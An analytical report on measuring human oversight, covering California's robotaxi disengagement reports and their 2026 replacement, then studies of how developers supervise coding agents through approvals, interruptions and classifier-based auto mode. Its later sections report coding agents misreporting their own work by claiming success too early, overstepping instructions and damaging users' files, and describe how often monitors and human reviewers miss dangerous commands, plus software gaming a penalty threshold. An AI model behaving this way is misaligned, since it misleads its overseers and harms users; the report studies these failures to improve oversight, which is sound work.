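California's testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to a history note in the California Code of Regulations. The code's section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered two kinds of event in cars with a test driver. In the first, a detected failure of the technology ends automated mode. In the second, the safe operation of the vehicle "requires" the test driver to take immediate manual control. Companies also had to report the type of road, the cause in plain language, who ended automated mode, and the miles each vehicle drove each month.

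In the invented log of ten robotaxis, the two fault warnings clearly meet this definition and the three switch-offs at the depot clearly don't. The two blocked lanes and the five times a safety driver braked for a pedestrian may or may not count, depending on what safety "required". The company could therefore report as few as two disengagements (one every 500 miles) or as many as nine (one every 111 miles).

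The usual summary of these reports is **miles per disengagement**, the miles driven in automated mode divided by the number of disengagements. In the reports for 2016, which IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* analyses, Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. Nine companies tested on the road that year, and Waymo drove over 95% of their total miles but had under 5% of their 2,578 disengagements, so the other eight must have averaged fewer than 14 miles per disengagement. None of the year's disengagements led to an accident.

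### Google's simulated contacts

Google, whose car project later became Waymo, used a simulator to estimate what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over. In its first filing, which also had to cover failures of the technology, the company reported 69 occasions on which a driver had taken manual control for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2016). Google concluded from the simulations that in 13 of them the driver had prevented the car from touching another object. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and another driver's recklessness would have caused the other three.

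On these figures, 56 of the 69 takeovers, or 81%, would have ended without contact even if the driver had done nothing. This is the information that a takeover log lacks. The method, called **counterfactual simulation**, generally works like this:

1. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's recordings, including the road, the car's speed and the movements of everyone nearby.
2. They remove the human's action, so that the driving software stays in control past the moment of the takeover.
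3. They decide how the other road users behave from then on. They can replay the recorded movements, or give each person and vehicle a model that reacts to the car.
4. They run the scene forward and check whether the car touches anything.
5. If it does, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hits.

A small error in the simulation's assumptions can put a takeover in the wrong category. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a van stops across its lane 25 metres ahead, and the test driver swerves. In the simulation, the software brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The car travels 7.5 metres before braking and needs another 18.75 to stop, so it hits the van at about 3.9 metres per second (9 miles an hour). If the delay is 0.4 seconds, the car stops 25 centimetres short, and the takeover no longer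 counts as having prevented a crash.

The third step leaves the most room for error, because the recorded movements already include people's responses to the takeover. If a pedestrian began to cross because the test driver had braked, a plain replay sends them in front of a car that is still moving. The simulator counts a contact that a real person would probably have avoided by staying on the kerb. Reactive models can err in the other direction. If every simulated pedestrian is alert and quick to jump back, hardly any takeover will seem necessary.

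Simulating the sensors causes a similar problem. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the simulator has to generate what its cameras would have seen. If that view is cleaner than a real street, the software appears to perform better than it would on the road. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash had this weakness. But Volvo also simulated many versions of the pedestrian's movements, which is better than a single replay because it gives the share of cases that end in contact instead of a yes or no.

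A simulated drive can be unsafe even if the car hits nothing. Most people would want the driver to take over if the car was about to pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare. If such near misses were common among Google's other 56 cases, the number of takeovers that mattered was well above 13. The simulator also starts from takeovers, so it can't find cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't. Google was testing its own software with its own simulator, and an outsider could check the results only with the recordings.

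### Chance and small numbers

A company that reports 10 takeovers in 100,000 miles has averaged one every 10,000 miles, but the count depends partly on chance. If takeovers happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.8 to 18.4 for the expected count. The true average could plausibly be anything from one takeover every 5,400 miles to one every 20,900.

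Real takeover counts probably vary more than this. One badly mapped junction can cause five takeovers in a week, so the events aren't independent and the interval should be wider.

The calculation is simpler when nothing happens. If events occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives a rule of thumb:

upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence = 3 / *n*

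California's new rules require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Completing the 50,000 driverless miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less often than about once every 16,700 miles. The required mileage can reveal that a system is unsafe but is too low to show that it is safe, which may be why the DMV also requires a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence.

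Deaths are so rare that using them to test safety requires very long driving distances. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate, as in the rule above, gives 275 million miles.

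A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. So regulators looked for something more frequent than deaths to count, and takeovers were the obvious candidate.

### The last figures

The DMV published its last annual disengagement reports in February 2026. They covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The table gives the totals for three companies from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes the rapid deployment of robotaxis. The last column adds the Poisson interval.

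| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The intervals don't come close to overlapping, so chance doesn't explain the differences. But that doesn't mean Zoox had the best software. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

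Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, but Consumer Watchdog's headline also presents that average as a limit, stating that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If the disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

### How identical software gets different scores

Route choice alone can produce large differences in takeover rates. Suppose two companies run the same software, which needs a takeover every 50,000 miles on wide suburban roads and every 5,000 miles downtown. Each company drives 100,000 miles. The first does 90% of its testing in the suburbs and expects 3.8 takeovers, or one every 26,300 miles. The second does 90% downtown and expects 18.2, or one every 5,500 miles, so the first company looks almost five times better.

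Route choice may similarly affect the comparison between Zoox and Waymo. The newsletter Understanding Robots describes a free Zoox service in San Francisco whose rides start at a storefront and end at one of a dozen or so hand-picked destinations, while Waymo serves the whole city. If Zoox also does much of its testing on well-rehearsed routes, one would expect a low disengagement count.

The number of takeovers also depends on how readily safety drivers step in. In the earlier example of 100 awkward situations, an alert driver made four forced takeovers and five precautionary ones. If the company told its drivers to take over whenever they were in any doubt, the precautionary takeovers might rise to 20 and the total from 9 to 24. The company would look far worse, although its cars had become less dangerous to the people around them. Ranking companies by disengagements therefore pressures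 them to have their drivers wait longer before stepping in. The rule gives some protection by letting a company leave out takeovers that safety didn't require, but then the score depends on how strictly each company judges its own drivers.

Reporting rules add a third bias. The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. Suppose the first company in the example starts a commercial service in the suburbs once its software is good enough there. Its suburban miles are no longer reported, and the remaining 10,000 test miles are all downtown. Its score drops from 26,300 miles per disengagement to 5,000 without any change in the software.

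This third bias grew as the industry matured. Waymo's whole fleet drives over four million miles a week, more than the full year of California testing shown in the table. Driving more test miles would narrow the interval around the misleading number but wouldn't correct any of the three biases.

### Why the DMV dropped disengagements

In April 2025, the DMV proposed collecting more information about disengagements. Companies applying to test without a driver would have to report every disengagement of the past year, with all the contributing factors and what the company had done about them (California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025)). Companies objected, and by December 2025 the department had accepted the argument that it should collect reports of system failures instead (California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*). It adopted the final rules on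 28 April 2026.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a system failure. Companies had argued that disengagements, system failures and stuck vehicles capture similar situations, and that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety.

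The biases above support much of this. But the DMV also wrote that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's text doesn't support that. Companies didn't have to report a driver switching the system off at the depot. If they were reporting such events anyway, the DMV could have told them to stop.

Signs of loose reporting had appeared years earlier. According to Consumer Watchdog, the DMV had eight companies, including Waymo and Zoox, clarify vague information after the 2017 reports. In 2020, Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, but noted that the testing companies questioned the data's value. Companies that do badly on a measure have an interest in abolishing it, but here their criticism was largely sound.

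### The new measures

Three of the new measures concern how the vehicle performs:

- **System failures.** A company must report each case in which a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".
- **Immobilisations.** When a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company must report details such as how long it stood before a person drove it away, what staff tried first, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle.
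- **Hard braking.** A company must report when the automated system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

Companies must also report miles, crashes and the notices police can now issue for a driverless car's traffic violations. Reports on system failures, miles and hard braking are due monthly, and companies must start filing them 120 days after the rules take effect. According to the DMV's February announcement, the reports on system failures, immobilisations and miles would cover deployment as well as testing, which would fill the largest gap in the old reports.

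The table applies the old and new rules to six invented events.

| Event | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| A fault warning appears and the test driver takes over | Disengagement | System failure |
| The car doesn't slow for a pedestrian, no fault appears, and the test driver brakes | Disengagement | System failure only if the company considers the mistake a malfunction |
| The test driver brakes for a pedestrian to whom the car might have yielded | Depends on what safety required | Probably nothing |
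| The test driver switches the system off at the depot | Nothing | Nothing |
| The car brakes hard for a shadow on a 45 mph road, then drives on | Nothing | Hard braking |
| A driverless car blocks a lane until an employee arrives and drives it away | Disengagement if safety required the company to deactivate the system, and only in testing | Immobilisation |

### Does the narrower definition leave more to the company?

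One objection to the change is that it gives companies more freedom to decide which takeovers count. A company previously had to judge whether safety required the takeover, and now has to judge whether there was a malfunction and whether the driver was responding to it.

The second row of the table shows why this matters. Suppose Uber's Tempe car had been testing in California, and an attentive operator had braked in time while the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. The old rule would plainly have counted this as a disengagement. Under the new rule, an engineer could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, because the software did what its programmers had written. The DMV could reply that the system's performance was "degraded", and that the reporting form lists software issues among the possible causes. The wording permits either reading, and the company interprets it before the DMV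 does.

The hard-braking measure wouldn't catch this case either, since it covers braking by the automated system and Uber's car hardly braked. It will produce reports about a car that brakes too much, but may produce none about a car that brakes too little if a good test driver takes over in time. Regulators most need to hear about takeovers like these, in which the system has made an error it hasn't detected.

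The objection is much weaker for the other two measures. Whether a car slowed by 3 metres per second at a given braking rate is a matter of record. The company also has to report what type of object the system braked for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing, so anyone with the data can calculate the time to collision. The company can answer "no recognized object", and a high share of such answers would suggest that the cars brake when nothing is there.

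Fixed thresholds have their own weakness because engineers can design around them. A car that brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared never triggers a report, but from 15 metres per second it needs about 4 metres more to stop than one that brakes at 6. A company would be foolish to make its cars less safe to avoid reports, but software trained to avoid a penalty can easily find such a solution, as the spacecraft that learned never to land shows.

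The DMV could have removed the company's judgement from takeover reports too, by requiring companies to report every takeover. A draft of the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required manufacturers to report "any" disengagement. The count would then again include switch-offs at the depot and takeovers by nervous drivers, which would make it more difficult to interpret, though also harder to manipulate. A company could make the count easier to interpret by labelling each takeover with its cause and keeping the video for the DMV to sample.

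Under the adopted rules, the DMV can ask for supplementary information about a reported failure. It can also request records of other safety incidents it learns about, but it is unlikely to learn about a takeover that nobody reports. The objection is therefore right about takeovers, although the new rules as a whole give the public more verifiable data than the old ones did.

The new system may not last in its present form. The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court, and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them.

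### Trends within one fleet

Comparing one company's fleet across years avoids some of these problems, because the company's definitions and instructions to drivers may change little. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported that Waymo went from 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 to 29,945 in 2020, when it narrowly led Cruise. By 2025, Waymo's figure had fallen by about a third, to 19,234.

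The easier driving probably moved to Waymo's commercial service, leaving the harder work for the test drivers. Waymo's software is unlikely to have got worse over five years in which the company took the drivers out of thousands of cars. The rise before 2020 probably reflects better software, since a nearly sixfold change is large and Waymo's commercial driverless service was still small, but the same shift could have hidden some of that improvement.

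Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, its 2025 mileage would have produced about 77 disengagements. It reported 244, and chance can't explain a difference that large. New software, a new vehicle or harder roads could each explain it, but the totals don't show which. Consumer Watchdog took the decline as evidence that Nuro's technology was unproven. A more cautious conclusion is that something changed and that a regulator should ask what it was.

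Takeovers are most useful for this sort of early warning because they accumulate much faster than crashes. Suppose a fleet has one takeover every 20,000 miles and one crash every million, and an update halves both rates. Between the million miles before the update and the million after it, takeovers should fall from about 50 to 25. The 95% intervals are 37 to 66 and 16 to 37, so the improvement is just distinguishable from chance. Expected crashes would fall from 1 to 0.5, a difference too small to detect. Showing the improvement as clearly with crashes would take 50 million miles before the update and 50 million after it.

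To get a meaningful result, the company has to run both versions on the same routes, give drivers the same instructions, and have evidence that they are watching as closely as before. Splitting the takeovers by cause helps show whether they are. If an update was meant to improve left turns, takeovers at left turns should fall while the others stay level, whereas inattention would probably reduce them all.

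### Driverless crash data

Once a company removes the safety driver, there are no takeovers from the driver's seat to count, and crashes become the main evidence. Waymo claims more than 270 million driverless miles up to July 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, which quotes the figure, that is enough for a rigorous comparison with human drivers. The newsletter also points out that a vehicle's performance with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its performance without one. Measuring driverless performance therefore requires driverless miles, however many supervised miles a company has recorded.

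A record of 270 million miles can show more about common crashes than about rare ones. If human drivers had one type of crash every million miles, they would have 270 over that distance. A fleet with half as many, 135, would have a 95% interval of 113 to 160, well below the human figure. For deaths, the same mileage is not quite enough. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles, and even a fleet with none would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed.

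That total also combines miles driven by old and new software. At four million miles a week, a version on the road for six months would have driven only about 100 million miles, and an upper bound for that version could use only those miles. The human rate is an average over all American roads, including rural highways that robotaxis seldom use. A fair comparison would use human crashes from the same streets and allow for the minor ones that people never report.

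Crash counts, like takeover counts, are poor evidence of safety without the number of miles driven. The California DMV had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026, according to its website. Dividing that total by the 9 million test miles in the last annual report would give the wrong rate, because the collision reports go back years and the miles cover only twelve months. The total also doesn't separate scraped bumpers from serious injuries, or crashes the car caused from those in which another driver hit it while it was waiting at a light.

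Other companies have much less evidence of safety. The newsletter Understanding Robots counted 578 vehicles registered for Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas, at least 158 of them without a steering wheel or pedals, but found no good data yet on their safety. It took Tesla's decision to expand as a credible signal that the company believes the cars are safe enough, though this is evidence of Tesla's confidence more than of the cars' safety.

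Crash rates also miss harm that involves no collision, such as the delay when a Waymo vehicle held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. A crash report wouldn't have covered that delay, and neither would a disengagement report if the car was in commercial service. An immobilisation report records whether the vehicle was blocking an active emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other.

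## Approvals, questions and interruptions in the supervision of software agents

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often test drivers took over. The companies that sell coding agents hold the largest collections of data on them, but decide for themselves what to count and publish. University researchers published several studies in 2026 that provide a partial check on the companies' data.

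### Four ways to step in

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a login page load faster. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. This stretch of work is called a **turn**, and a session usually has several. The developer can step in at different points.

| What the developer does | Kind of intervention | What the log holds |
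|---|---|---|
| Refuses a command at a permission prompt | Override | Every prompt, approved or refused |
| Answers the agent's question | Guidance | The question and the answer |
| Interrupts the agent mid-turn | Override, often followed by guidance | Only the interruptions |
| Finishes the work by hand | Takeover | Often nothing, because the work happens outside the agent |

Permission prompts are a form of management by consent. Most agents also let the developer switch the prompts off, which amounts to management by exception.

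### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic cannot link these actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, its staff couldn't read the underlying conversations, so they had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify them.

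| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Over the same months, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

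At a rate of 9% per turn, a session of 20 turns has nearly two interruptions on average, so experienced users may well interrupt most of their longer sessions. The fall among Anthropic's staff doesn't contradict the rise among customers, because the staff figure follows a single workforce over time and counts interventions per session, while the customer figure compares people with different amounts of experience and counts interruptions per turn.

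### Why interruptions rise when approvals fall

Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It considers these interruptions a sign of active monitoring.

That is plausible, but weaker control could produce the same figures. Suppose that in 100 turns an agent attempts 12 actions a developer would object to. With approval prompts on, she refuses seven and stops five by interrupting. With prompts off, she watches the screen and interrupts nine times, but notices the other three actions only after the turn has ended. Her interruptions have risen from 5% of turns to 9%, as in Anthropic's data, but she now stops only nine unwanted actions in time, down from 12.

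Approval settings alone probably don't explain the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9%. If everyone interrupted at one fixed rate in auto-approved sessions and another in the rest, those rates would have to be 21% and 1% to produce the rise, assuming sessions of equal length. A gap that wide is hard to believe, so experienced users who still approve by hand probably interrupt more too. But the calculation covers only full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Sessions with such rules have fewer prompts even when full auto-approval is off.

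Longer turns could explain the whole increase in interruptions, even if users were no more vigilant. If a developer is equally likely to interrupt in any minute, a turn that lasts 1.8 times as long raises the chance of an interruption from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user has more expertise in the subject. Interruptions per hour of agent work would therefore be a better measure for comparing users.

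Another plausible explanation, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote, is that experienced users bring harder tasks. People interrupt more often on complex tasks. In the data from other companies' agents, people were involved in at most 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. If experienced users do bring harder tasks, they would approve less and interrupt more even if nobody's habits had changed. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of equal difficulty would test this.

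The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. Anthropic's comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. Users this active may have switched off approval prompts in their first week. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out.

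Independent evidence suggests that supervision depends a great deal on the person supervising. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70.3%. A developer's standing within a project also seems to matter. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that projects had accepted and found that core developers reviewed the agent's work more deeply, while occasional contributors tended to merge it even when verification was incomplete.

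Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who grant more autonomy compensate for it elsewhere, but found none. These developers more often approved actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. The comparison did not cover interruptions, so it does not refute Anthropic's account, but it weakens the assumption that experienced users have replaced one kind of care with an equally good one.

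### Questions from the agent

In Anthropic's data from 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%).

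An agent with a sensible rule for asking would ask more on harder tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. The reasons for interrupting Claude are also mixed. People interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases and because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive in 17%. Another 14% of interruptions are hardly evidence of an error, because people already had enough help to go on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

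*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work logged. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues describe their share of agent-initiated stops as much lower than Anthropic's. Their volunteers are early adopters and may give clearer instructions. The two teams may also have counted differently, since some of the stops Anthropic lists, such as requests for a password, aren't clarifying questions in the ordinary sense. Until somebody applies one definition to both datasets, the claim that the agent asks more often than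 people interrupt remains unsettled.

Counting questions also leaves out the ones an agent should have asked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 moments in 20,574 sessions when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important. A question might therefore have prevented the misreading in about 1,900 cases. This number is rough because a language model assigned the causes and matched human experts only 72% of the time.

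### Corrections after the turn

Users mostly correct an agent after it has stopped. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users followed about 46% of their prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. They did this roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. A company that published only its interruption rate would leave out most of this feedback.

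Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of visible resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user, but only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In the others, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. The method also starts from developers' objections, so it excludes any mistake that the agent repaired before the developer complained. In 22.58% of episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early, so a supervisor who waits for the agent to announce that it has finished may be relying on a false report.

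In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, a study of Copilot's agent, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and found no human intervention in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, the median was two rounds of exchange. Some also took over part of the work by adding their own commits. But a pull request that nobody touched may have been either good enough to accept or not worth answering, and the study measures intervention per pull request rather than per prompt.

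Developers can also override an agent silently, by discarding what it wrote. Baumann and colleagues report that only 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in users' commits. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, which they note could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Their security scan suggests that less scrutiny is at least part of the reason, since those sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together. However, the projects may have differed in other ways.

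### The 93% approval rate

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate doesn't show how carefully users review an agent's commands. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, 70 of them for commands they don't want. The first reads every prompt and refuses those 70. The second hardly looks and refuses 70 at random, which stops about five of the unwanted commands and lets about 65 through. Both have approved 93%. A rate as high as 97% doesn't by itself support Anthropic's argument that it "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", because even careful users of a very good agent should approve nearly everything.

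A developer may also read a prompt and still not know what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 the user let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). Prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves anything hidden in that script.

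To tell whether people approve proposals because they are good or because they haven't read them, a company needs prompts whose right answer it already knows. Anthropic used such prompts in a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage.

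Users refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like the alert fatigue seen in hospital wards. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers did slightly better than clicking at random. If they refused ordinary prompts 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous prompts gives a sensitivity of about 0.8, compared with 2.4 for Northside's doctors. After 50 prompts, the testers' sensitivity would be about 0.2. These values are only indicative because the two refusal rates come from different groups of people.

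Adding a human check on top of the classifier would have helped very little in this test. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to working developers. The testers had no codebase or customers of their own at risk, and someone with a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. Willison, a commentator who accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic warned that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

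Anthropic also found that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. They may still be reviewing the commands, because a command often carries out a plan the user has already approved, and a developer who has corrected the plan should have fewer objections to its steps.

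Developers' own accounts suggest that some prompts go unread. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% told Wu and colleagues that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who reviewed less code, the share was 67%, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Many approvals of dangerous commands are probably careless, but nobody has measured how many of the 93% or 97% are.

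Approval rates from before and after August 2026 will not be comparable. Under auto mode, most actions no longer reach the user, and Claude Code returns to manual prompts only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The actions users are then asked to approve should be more questionable than before, so users could refuse a larger share of them without being more careful.

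### Success with help and success alone

OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, has published a measure of how much help its researchers give agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on research tasks generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours "involved 1 or more interventions". In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

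OpenAI's statistic counts tasks in which a person stepped in, whether or not the agent would have managed alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these tasks "required" an intervention, but some of the interventions may have been precautionary, like a safety driver's unnecessary braking. OpenAI does write, however, that agents need significant steering to succeed.

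A single success rate hides how much of the work the agent did unaided, as two invented agents show.

| Out of 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without help | 60 | 30 |
| Succeeded with help | 20 | 50 |
| Failed | 20 | 20 |

Both agents have a success rate of 80%. A is the better choice for a researcher who wants to leave an agent running overnight, but B may be almost as useful to someone who sits beside it all day. More than half of B's successes involved help, as in OpenAI's data. If nobody had stepped in, B would have completed between 30 and 80 tasks, assuming that help never did any harm. Only a trial without people, like the final tests of the HIL-SERL robots, could narrow that range.

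The amount of help also matters. OpenAI's "1 or more" covers both a six-hour task that succeeds after one ten-minute correction, which saves most of a working day, and one that takes five hours of steering, which saves very little. The figure also leaves out interventions in failed tasks, so it can't show how often a person's help rescues a task. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones, which could have shifted the result in either direction.

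Anthropic's internal figures are a little more informative, because they show that success rose while interventions fell. But the success rate doubled on the most difficult of four categories of task, whereas the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is an average for sessions in general. The figures therefore don't establish that Claude doubled its success on hard tasks with less help. If staff had started to divide their work into shorter sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even with the same amount of steering. The success rate is also based on Claude's own assessment of whether it had succeeded.

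Unlike a company's usage data, a benchmark can hold the supervisor constant. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks, with the same simulated user for every agent, and records both whether the final code is correct and how much guidance the agent needed. Agents that needed more correction performed markedly worse, and differences in supervisors' patience or experience cannot explain this result. However, the simulated user cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn or edit a file, so the benchmark does not cover interruptions or takeovers.

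## Designing oversight roles around these signals

A developer who works with a coding agent answers its questions, reviews its commands, takes over when it gets stuck and works out afterwards what went wrong. One person can do all four jobs because the agent waits for answers and the developer can usually restore an earlier copy of the code. Waiting and undoing mistakes are harder in a robotaxi fleet or a hospital ward, so managers there have to decide who does which job and what each person needs to do it well.

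### Four jobs

An **adviser** answers guidance requests, a **reviewer** accepts or declines recommendations, and a **standby operator** takes over. An **incident team** limits the damage when something goes wrong and then looks for the cause.

| | Adviser | Reviewer | Standby operator | Incident team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The scene, the question, and what the machine will do without an answer | Evidence about the case that the machine lacks | A continuous view of the task and the machine's state | Logs and video from the whole fleet, including quiet periods |
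| Time | Enough to look properly while the machine waits somewhere safe | Enough to check every case they sign | More than a slow person needs, plus time for the manoeuvre | Minutes to stop the harm, weeks to explain it |
| Authority | To answer "I can't tell" and pass the request on | To decline as easily as to accept | To take over without asking anyone | To pause the service |
| Training | Recorded requests with known answers | The subject itself and the machine's typical errors | Regular manual work and simulated faults | Rehearsals with the emergency services |
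| Workload | Some idle time in every shift | A cap on cases per day | No competing task | Spare staff on call |

An adviser who can answer only "yes" or "no" has to guess when the picture is unclear, and the vehicle then acts on the guess as if it were certain. A third answer, "I can't tell", would send the question to a colleague. If advisers used it for 2% of requests, the pool's workload would rise by about 2%, which would be worthwhile if unclear pictures cause most of the wrong answers.

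Reviewers' main constraint is usually time. Suppose a reviewer gets 400 proposals in a shift with 400 working minutes, and a proper check takes three minutes. She can check 133 of them, so two-thirds go through unread even if she works without a break. Asking her to be more careful would only reduce the number she reads. Her manager can instead hire two more reviewers, or let the machine act on the least risky proposals without review.

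The override rate also depends partly on how much effort it takes to decline a recommendation. In Allegheny County, a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation but not to go along with it. That may be sensible when the machine is usually right and a child could die if a case is missed, but it makes agreeing easier than overriding.

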